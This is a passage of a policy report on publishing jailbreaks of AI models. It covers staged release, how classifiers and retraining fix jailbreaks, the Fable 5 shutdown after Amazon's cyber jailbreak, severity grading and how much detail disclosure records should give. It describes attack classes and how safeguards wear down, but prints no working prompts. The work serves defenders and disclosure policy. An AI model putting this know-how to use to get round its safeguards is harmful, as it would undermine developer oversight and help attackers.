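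MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model later that year, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against them. The objection about access is the stronger one, since outsiders could hardly check OpenAI's claims about a model they couldn't use.

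A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that researchers could study how to detect such text. For several months the team gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, and then released it to everyone. Selective sharing was evidently workable when one small team controlled the model and the stakes were modest.

Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. Their release was an example of the unilateralist's curse if OpenAI's fears were justified, and a benefit if they were not. By November other groups had released larger models too, and OpenAI's staged release was protecting very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

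### Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", while critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that the critics' points are reasonable for software because of conditions particular to that field, and that nobody should assume the same conditions hold in AI.

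Their test is whether publishing a finding would help people prevent harm more than it helps people cause it. For attackers, the answer depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it depends on the same two questions, and also on whether publication will bring more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

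Software does well on this test. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Mechanical locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help other countries defend against it.

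Shevlane and Dafoe liken much of AI misuse to flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. The paper tentatively concludes that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. It considers only security, so a finding that would reduce security if published might still be worth publishing for other reasons, such as holding a company to account.

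The paper also rejects the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. It recommends that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for setting norms, since otherwise every researcher can use the others as an excuse to publish. It is less convincing for someone who has found a jailbreak and knows that another group will publish the same prompt tomorrow, because withholding it for one more day protects almost nobody.

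A jailbreak doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is a flaw in a product, unlike the trust people place in a voice, and the product usually has a developer who can do something about it, though how much varies widely.

### Three jailbreaks under the same test

If a jailbreak works on a single hosted model and the developer can block it by updating a safeguard classifier, the norms of software security apply fairly well. The classifier runs on the developer's servers, so the update protects every user at once, much like a fix to a website. Publishing the exact prompt before the fix would help attackers and add little to the defense, since a private report already gives the developer what it needs. After the fix, outsiders can use the prompt to check that the fix works, and the prompt is of little use to attackers if the fix also stops close variants. That is far from guaranteed, so a finder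 should test close variants before putting the prompt in a record that nobody can edit.

When a jailbreak works on many vendors' models, each vendor may be able to fix it but has to do so separately. If ten vendors each have an independent 90% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all ten finish in time is only about 35%. An exact prompt published on day 90 would therefore probably still work on at least one vendor's model.

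Private reports are also less adequate here, because the finder may not know every company that is affected. Publishing the class of technique would alert those companies at a lower risk than publishing the prompt. The finder could then send the prompt to vendors who ask for it, but this would recreate the H5N1 problem on a smaller scale. If 20 recipients each had a 2% chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak would be about a third. But AI vendors are easier to identify than every laboratory that might need flu data, and many already have staff who handle security reports. The failure of redaction in 2012 therefore doesn't prove that selective sharing of jailbreaks would fail, though it is a warning about the practical work involved.

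A jailbreak of an open-weight model most resembles the master-key flaw. The developer can train the next version to resist it, but an attacker can keep using the old one. Companies that host the model can add classifiers if they are warned about the jailbreak. They may also need the prompt for testing, but it doesn't have to be public.

Publication arguably matters less in this case, because people with enough skill can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals and so don't need a jailbreak. The exact prompt would mostly help the much larger group of people who can run a model but can't modify it, and it would stay useful to them for as long as the old model was worth running. The botulinum team planned to wait for an antitoxin, but waiting for a fix to reach every copy of a model would mean withholding the prompt indefinitely.

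## How fixes to AI models interact with a permanent record

A jailbreak in an irreversible record stays the same while the models it could be used against keep changing. A prompt that works in March may fail in April because a developer has released a fix, then work again a year later on a new model. The danger of an old record therefore depends on how quickly and completely developers can fix their models, and on how many unfixed models people still run.

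### Kinds of fix

The narrowest fix is a filter that blocks particular wording. A developer can deploy one quickly, and it blocks few innocent requests because few contain that wording. But an attacker can often get past it by misspelling a word or translating a sentence.

Updating a safeguard classifier takes longer but can stop more, because the classifier can recognize some rewordings that were not in its training examples. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its trained refusals are often months behind the latest attacks. Developers can update a separate classifier much more often.

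Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such update, meant to stop the classifier from blocking harmless questions. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The update cut biology blocks by about 85%. A developer that only wants to block more can move faster. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

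Classifiers now need less computation and disrupt ordinary use less. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested an early version on 5,000 ordinary conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic. At a million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 3,800 and 500 daily refusals, most of them probably mistaken.

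Retraining changes what the model itself refuses, so the protection is present wherever the new version is used. This is usually the slowest fix. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the training examples, and the developer can't correct that by adjusting a threshold, as they could with a classifier. Even after retraining, the model may refuse the wordings it was trained on but still answer others.

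Withdrawing the model is the only fix that stops every wording of a jailbreak at once. It can take only a few hours, but it also blocks every legitimate request.

Developers also have to decide whether users can see a block. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with AI development, then reversed the decision after complaints. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because they have to withstand probing, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. An attacker who tries a recorded prompt and sees a block knows at once that the prompt has stopped working and needs rewording. Hiding the block withholds that information, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell why an answer is poor, and Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

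### From one example to many variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a family of attacks after seeing only one. For each of six known attack strategies, they gave each defense a few successful examples. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the defenses learned from these along with ordinary requests.

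The best defense was to retrain a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model. With one example of each attack strategy, this cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants of the same strategies more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

The difference between those two numbers matters a great deal to a persistent attacker. For a jailbreak that originally worked 60% of the time, a 240-fold cut leaves a success rate of 0.25%, and a 15-fold cut leaves 4%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once with the original strategy and about an 87% chance with an altered one.

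Attacks got past the best defense about 12% of the time without the imitations, compared with 1.3% when it had all of them. A defense that searched for patterns in the wording also worked well against similar attacks, but it lost much more of its effectiveness when the attacks changed.

These results are now dated. The researchers tested GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, using altered attacks they had prepared in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can study a defense and design around it. They also warn that fast fixing is a poor strategy when a single harmful answer could do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to notice. A verbatim record on a blockchain shortens that time, because attackers can read it as soon as the developer can.

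Classifiers also go out of date. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining the detector every week largely solved this. When the detector was set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. The detector labeled the new training data itself and did as well as one trained on human labels. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually in 2023, and it would probably fail against a completely new technique. To catch new techniques, the researchers built a second system that combines a suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful requests and checks whether a model answers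 them. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some unfamiliar ones.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercially used classifier that a group of AI agents updates from live traffic. When the agents confirm a new kind of jailbreak or a neglected category of harm, they produce a new version of the classifier. Such a system can respond to attacks that nobody has reported, but only after someone has tried them on that developer's service. It does not protect competitors that still have the same weakness.

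### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. When a classifier blocked a question, the system passed it to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

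Within two days, researchers at Amazon had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards and gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

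Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

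### How serious the Amazon jailbreak was

Anthropic said that the technique had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later tested this claim and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

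The government considered the jailbreak much more serious. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* relays the claim that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Nolan also mentions a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the evidence was unclear.

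Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had only asked for ordinary defensive work, and that any fix that blocked such requests would make the model worse at repairing software. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that about 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls. The signers agreed that Anthropic's most advanced models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but said other models could do the same.

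Anthropic's evidence is more specific because it named the models that reproduced the results. But the company was defending its own product and chose the outside expert. Its tests show that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little, though not what a more determined person could have extracted with the same technique. The two sides were also partly answering different questions, since a safeguard can fail to block something it was supposed to block even if the same answer is available elsewhere.

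### What the fix stopped and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Anthropic said the answers that still get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

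The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants. Even that technique could work if repeated. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though monitoring might catch them first.

Anthropic admitted that the fix made the classifier flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. it-daily's *False Positives* describes a case in which Fable 5 switched to the older model when asked to look for unused lines in a program. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to be among the most affected. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was the harm she had predicted. Anthropic later relaxed the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures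 and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

By June 15, a blog post and at least one major news site had printed the wording of the technique. It was then practically impossible to retract, and the fix was still two weeks away. But nobody in the general public could use the technique on Fable 5, because the model was offline. Withdrawing the model had the same effect as an embargo, but with much greater drawbacks. Had the wording spread while Fable 5 was running, readers could have used it before the developer finished the fix.

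A permanent record can also prolong the side effects of a fix. While a technique remains public, a developer has a reason to keep blocking it, and similar but harmless requests keep going unanswered. In this case the record probably made little difference, since the technique was simple enough that many people could find it themselves. A record would matter more for an obscure jailbreak that also resembled ordinary work.

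### Old attacks on new models

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team, which tests safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute, took about 10 minutes to break the first, using a public attack it already knew, and over seven hours to break the second. Better safeguards don't account for all of this roughly 40-fold increase if the public record saved the team time on the first model, as it may have.

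Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate spending on safeguards and little to the models' growing intelligence. Protection is therefore uneven. One model's safeguards held for about five hours against requests about biological misuse but failed in about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A prompt that fails on one topic may still work on another, and a new model from a company that spends less may be easier to attack than a competitor's older one.

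Most evidence suggests that published attacks become less effective on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell with each newer model. But larger models follow complicated instructions better, so if an old prompt gets past a new model's refusals, the answer may be more complete and more dangerous than an older model's.

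Success rates don't always fall, though. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that revises prompts over several rounds | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
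| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, yet persuasion worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model for that round, which may have exaggerated the difference. Some of Fable 5's advantage also came from not answering. It replied to 56% of the attempts in the multi-round search, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about 10% of the time on Fable 5 and 12% on Fable 5.1. So relaxing safeguards that annoy legitimate users may also let more old attacks work again. Missing replies don't explain the difference in persuasion, which remained large among the requests that got a reply.

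Franco's attacking model wrote new prompts for each target, so the results show a technique working again rather than a stored text. The fixed templates, which most closely resemble an old verbatim record, almost never worked on the two models they were tested on. The persuasion and search methods were already public by 2024. A prose description of a method can therefore stay useful long after the original prompts stop working.

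Progress against jailbreaks can also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's ranking, reports that expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, it found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. An old record of a jailbreak that a developer appears to have fixed can therefore remain dangerous in a subject the developer neglected.

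### Copies that no fix reaches

Old copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable to recorded jailbreaks even after its developer releases a safer version. Davies saw much less progress on open-weight models than on hosted ones.

New open-weight models can resist old attacks. Maple and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to known attack prompts than to the same requests in plain form. Perhaps their developers had trained them on similar attacks, so that the attack wording itself prompted a refusal. Across all eight models tested, however, the attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. The rise was much larger, around 21 percentage points, in the group of models that the benchmark classes as accessible, though that group was small.

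An attack on an old copy of a model keeps working on that copy, but the copy doesn't become more capable by itself. People have less reason to use it once they can get better answers from newer models or ordinary search. The worst case for a permanent record is an open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak and still among the most capable that people can download.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

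The Fable 5 dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to grade a jailbreak. The draft severity scale that Anthropic has since proposed, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), is meant to supply one. The company is developing it with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0, or informational, to CJS-4, or critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

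- **Capability gain**, the advance over existing tools, is highest if the jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth**, the range of targets and tasks, is zero for a technique that works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** is highest if someone who already has the technique needs little skill or effort to attack with it.
- **Discoverability** can be zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, and is at its maximum once the technique is public.

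The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability, while its capability gain falls as other tools become able to do the same things. Because of that fall, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, which was severe in December 2021, now rates CJS-0.

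The draft doesn't discuss permanent records, so the table below is an inference from its rules. It shows how such a record might affect the score of a jailbreak that the finder first reports privately and then publishes there word for word.

| Event | Discoverability | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Low, if the technique is hard to find | Depends on what the jailbreak unlocks |
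| Permanent publication | Rises to the maximum and stays there | Unchanged |
| Complete fix on one model | Maximum | Falls to zero on that model |
| Other tools catch up | Maximum | Falls, perhaps to zero |
| The text works on a more capable model | Maximum | May rise again |

The last row shows the main difference from Log4Shell. An attacker learns nothing new from a model that finds Log4Shell today, and that is unlikely to change. A universal jailbreak can extract many different answers, so it can become valuable again whenever it works on a model with more knowledge. If only a few people have the text, the danger is still limited because the jailbreak is hard for others to discover, but if the text is in a permanent record, anyone can try it on the day the new model launches.

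A grade therefore applies to one jailbreak on one model on one date. A permanent entry that lists only "CJS-0" could mislead readers a year later. The record's keepers should date each grade, name the model, and add new grades as separate entries.

The scale also measures only what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. If five models will all help with the same attack, each developer can point to the other four and give its own jailbreak a low score, although the total danger may be high. This scoring is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first but less helpful for deciding whether to publish, because a permanent record of a technique that works on all five models could help attackers against each of them.

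### Test set and starting point

Defenders can use old attacks to check that a new model or classifier hasn't lost protection that an earlier one had. Piet and colleagues could build much of their dataset only because the Internet Archive had kept copies of JailbreakChat, a now-closed site where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. From 188 archived snapshots, they recovered 76 distinct jailbreaks that fitted the study, along with a history of each one's popularity, which they used to estimate when it had spread. Anyone else could have taken the same jailbreaks from the archive.

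Old collections of jailbreak prompts need a lot of cleaning before they are useful. The study also drew on prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from online communities. Of 2,674 distinct prompts, only about 900 were universal jailbreaks that fitted the study. Many of the others worked for only one purpose or weren't jailbreaks at all. An attacker who searches a raw archive has to filter out the same kinds of prompts.

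A passing score on old attacks can also be misleading. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* notes that most test collections are fixed, so a classifier can do well on them and still fail against later threats. In Franco's results for Fable 5, 99.96% of attacks using fixed templates failed, but a search that revises its prompts succeeded on one request in 20. If Anthropic had tested only with the templates, it could have reported the first figure without finding the second.

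An old jailbreak is useful to attackers mainly as something to modify. Peng and colleagues had a model imitate known attacks, which could help attackers as well as developers, although an attacker would have to test which imitations worked. In Franco's study, an open-weight model rewrote the attacks without human help, and successful ones usually took only one or two rounds of revision. These attacks began with the harmful request itself, so they don't show how much an old jailbreak would have helped. If automated tools can work without an old jailbreak, old records may save attackers less time than they used to.

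A published jailbreak probably helps attackers more than defenders at first, since a private copy would have been just as useful to the developer. The balance shifts toward defenders as fixes spread and the exact wording stops working on the leading models. It can shift back when a new model is vulnerable, and it may hardly change for unfixed open-weight copies.

As a test set, a public record has the advantage of reaching small developers and academics whom the finder wouldn't have thought to contact, and companies that don't exist yet. A restricted archive would reach fewer of them, but its keepers could withdraw an entry if an old attack began to work on a new model.

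## Whether to record the exact attack prompt

A jailbreak record that includes the exact prompt is easier to check than one that only describes the attack, but it is easier to misuse. The finder can share the prompt privately either way, so the only decision is whether to put it in a public record that nobody can edit.

### What the exact text is good for

Small changes in wording can decide whether a jailbreak works. Someone who tries to repeat an attack from a summary and fails can't tell whether the claim was false, the developer has fixed the flaw, or their own wording was slightly off. If the record includes the exact prompt, they can rule out the last explanation.

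Recording the exact prompt also lets the finder test whether a fix works. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a security researcher who worked with the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon University. The researcher had found seven jailbreaks for language models, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retried one and found that exactly the same prompts still worked.

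Because the wording hadn't changed, Anthropic could not attribute this result to a new variant. The account comes from one side, and because jailbreaks work only some of the time, a fix that stopped most attempts might still have let this one through. But without the original prompts, the researcher could not have made the comparison.

Developers need real examples to train classifiers and test later models. Peng and colleagues blocked most variants of an attack after seeing one successful example, and Piet and colleagues could study how detectors age only because an archive had kept old prompts. Summaries would have been of little use in either study.

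Most of these uses don't require publication. The researcher in the iGuRu.gr story needed only a private copy. After Amazon reported its Fable 5 findings, Anthropic could test whether weaker models gave the same answers and train a classifier to block the technique, all without a public record.

The argument for a public verbatim record is therefore that it reaches people a private report would miss. A small developer may never learn that a report exists. Whoever holds a private copy can lose it, refuse to share it, or give it only to friendly researchers. Someone who distrusts both the developer and its chosen testers can be sure of a result only by running the prompt themselves. This independent check matters because developers usually grade the jailbreaks of their own products.

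### What would have settled the June dispute

The dispute over Pliny the Liberator's Fable 5 screenshots in June 2026 shows how much such disputes depend on evidence that outsiders can't see. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have gotten useful information from the model about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said the answers that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material.

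Meanwhile, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported as fact that someone had bypassed the model's guardrails against cyberattacks. Readers had no good way to choose between the two accounts, and the table lists the evidence that would have helped.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Fable 5 write the answers? | Server logs showing which model replied | Anthropic |
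| Did the classifiers miss something they should have blocked? | The classifiers' decision on each prompt | Anthropic |
| Does the method work reliably? | The exact prompts and a count of all attempts, including failures | Pliny |
| Were the answers dangerous? | The full answers, a specialist's opinion, and other models' answers to the same questions | Pliny or Anthropic, with an outside specialist |
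| Would the method work on worse requests? | New tests with more dangerous requests | A tester who had the prompts |

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, which makes it harder to know which model wrote an answer. An answer from Opus 4.8 could mean that the classifier worked. This may explain some of the answers that Anthropic said were not Fable 5's.

Publishing the exact prompts would have settled only part of the dispute. Outsiders could have rerun them for at most about three days before the government's order took Fable 5 offline. By the time the model returned in July, Anthropic had changed the classifiers, so a prompt that failed after that might still have worked in June. The logs would have been better evidence, but only Anthropic had them, and its standard retention period for Fable data is 30 days.

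An independent tester with both the prompts and the logs could probably have answered most of these questions within days, without publishing either. But the tester could not have settled what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic used a narrow definition, which excludes coaxing a model past its refusals if the answer gives an attacker no real help. Under a broader definition, Pliny may have jailbroken Fable 5 even if everything Anthropic said was true.

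### What a verbatim record gives an attacker

A verbatim record gives readers the "recipe" for a jailbreak, as Anthropic calls it in its draft severity scale. If the prompt works on the first or second try, they need no skill and can use it within a minute of finding it.

Some people clearly want such help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Neither case shows that the attackers got their jailbreaks from a public record. Trim's business also suggests that some unskilled attackers can already buy tools they couldn't build themselves.

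The prompt may itself be harmful. Some attacks take place over a long conversation, where the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt for the next one, so a complete record includes those answers. Even a short prompt can name a real target or show a reader which question to ask. It can also contain personal information, as seven of the *APort Vault* messages did.

A finder can test a prompt only on models that already exist. If an old prompt has a 3% chance of working on each new model, and those chances are independent, it has about a 46% chance of working on at least one of the next 20. The chance could be far lower for prompts that developers have trained their models to refuse. But Anthropic considers it likely that people will eventually find universal jailbreaks even for well-defended models, and an old prompt could be one of them or part of one.

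### Whether leaving out the prompt protects anyone

Leaving out the prompt does little good if readers can easily reconstruct it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks at close to their reported success rates, eight of them from the papers' text alone.

This result seriously weakens the case that a description is safe, but it has limits. Of the 30 attacks, 22 had public code. The eight without code fell an average of about 4.5 percentage points short of the success rates in their papers, while the others exceeded theirs by an average of about 2 points.

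The difference was larger in a separate comparison of five attacks. Their average success rate was 66.5% when agents rebuilt them from the papers alone and 86.3% when the agents also had the code. The average in the papers themselves was 77.0%. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because those attacks had improved most when rebuilt, so the comparison may exaggerate the value of code. The gap ranged from about 5 points to almost 49 and tended to be larger for more complicated attacks. Omitting details therefore probably does more to prevent the reuse of a complicated attack than a simple one. Even a 66.5% success rate would be enough for many attackers, who need answers to only a few questions.

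The papers were also much more detailed than a typical public notice. Researchers write papers so that others can repeat their work, and a jailbreak paper often includes the template itself, so "text alone" can mean far more than a prose description. The study doesn't show how well an agent would do with only two sentences naming the kind of technique and the affected models.

A successful rebuild also doesn't mean that an attack works on current models. The comparisons with published results mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on GPT-5.1, which is newer than those models but now old too. The average success rate was 29.5%, with six attacks never succeeding and one succeeding 94% of the time.

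Attackers also have alternatives to jailbreaks. Sophos, a security company, found an uncensored AI service called Luciferus for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that it could generate malware. Someone willing to pay for such a service has less need for a published prompt. But the service may be much less capable than the leading hosted models, in which case a jailbreak of one of those models would still be valuable.

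Leaving out the prompt mainly protects against people who would copy an attack but wouldn't rebuild one or pay for an alternative. It may also delay more skilled attackers, though probably not for long if the attack's description is detailed. This protection matters most for a universal jailbreak that still works, because one prompt works for many different requests.

Pliny withheld a claimed universal jailbreak in July 2026, a month after posting the Fable 5 screenshots. Withholding a prompt keeps it from people who couldn't have devised the attack themselves, but it also prevents the public from rerunning the attack. The claim is then hard to assess unless the finder gives the prompt to someone both sides trust.

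### What readers gain at each level of detail

Each of the six levels of detail helps some readers more than others. In the table below, a defender is anyone who protects an AI product, and an auditor is an outsider who checks claims about it, such as a regulator or a journalist. An attacker is someone with no special skill who doesn't use AI agents to rebuild attacks.

| Level | Defender | Auditor | Unskilled attacker |
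|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | A reason to test | A claim to follow up | Almost nothing |
| 2. Class and models | An idea of what to test first | A way to compare products and spot shared weaknesses | A hint about which product to try |
| 3. Prose description | Enough to build similar attacks for testing | A rough attempt at reproduction | A method that may be too hard to use |
| 4. Reusable template | Many training examples and tests | A way to test how many subjects it works on | A working tool for many requests |
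| 5. Exact prompt | A precise test before and after a fix | The best check of the original claim | An attack to paste, often easy to adapt |
| 6. Harmful output | Examples for classifiers that check outputs | Evidence of how serious the failure was | Dangerous content without using a model |

Publishing only the fact that a jailbreak exists carries little risk, but such a notice is easy to fake. Adding the class of technique and the affected models makes it much more useful, because customers can then ask their suppliers about the problem and other developers can test for it. The record can also include the date, the number of attempts and the number of successes, which would help an auditor far more than an attacker.

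0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program, publishes records of roughly this kind. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public entries and 767 hidden ones. One public entry describes the general technique in a sentence, rates its severity as low and has a field for the affected models. 0DIN sells customers access to the hidden entries hundreds of days before publication, which gives defenders time to prepare, but any customer could leak them.

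A prose description of an attack helps defenders more than auditors. A developer's staff can use it to write their own attacks and learn from the ones that work, but an auditor whose attacks fail learns little about whether the original claim was true.

Defenders gain almost as much from a template as unskilled attackers do, but a private copy would help them just as much. If a jailbreak is narrow, the exact prompt may be the only version that works.

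Auditors need the harmful output to judge how serious a jailbreak is, as the June dispute showed. But a few specialists can read it privately and publish their opinion. Publishing the output does the most lasting damage, because the output stays harmful after the model is fixed. It may also be illegal in some countries.

### Which jailbreaks are safe to publish in full

Many jailbreaks unlock nothing dangerous. The message that beat Freysa won a prize the organizers had meant to give away, and players of Lakera's Gandalf game were trying to extract a password that protected nothing. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, because the company publishes those instructions. Full records of such attacks are useful for teaching and research, and making them permanent does little harm. The attacks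 would stay at CJS-0 on Anthropic's severity scale however public they became.

The other extreme is jailbreaks that help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic tries to block all Fable 5 requests for ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of systems such as power and water, because such help is worth far more to attackers than to defenders. It also blocks tasks that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits, since it can't yet reliably tell who is asking. A prompt that gets around either kind of block shouldn't go in an irreversible record, even after one developer has fixed it, because it may still work on other models. The public entry can name the class of technique and the affected models, and include a hash commitment that ties it to a private copy of the prompt.

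A jailbreak demonstrated on a harmless request may also work on a dangerous one. For example, a prompt that gets a model to insult a politician may work just as well when someone swaps in a question about nerve agents. A qualified tester should try the technique on dangerous requests and on several models before it is published. But even 60 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of about 5%, and the test can't cover models that don't exist yet.

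Narrow jailbreaks can be dangerous too. Anthropic's scale lets assessors raise the grade of a narrow or unreliable technique if it produces something severe, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's universal jailbreaks came from combining simple public techniques, so a minor trick may be more useful to attackers than it looks. But if the trick is already widely known, another copy helps them very little.

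A developer that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to call a jailbreak minor, but doing so weakens its case for keeping the prompt secret. If Pliny's method could produce only the general information that Anthropic described, publishing the prompts would have done little harm. Anthropic could still have objected that the method might work on more dangerous requests, but it would then have had to admit that the screenshots did not show how serious the problem was.

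## Ways to prove a finding without publishing it

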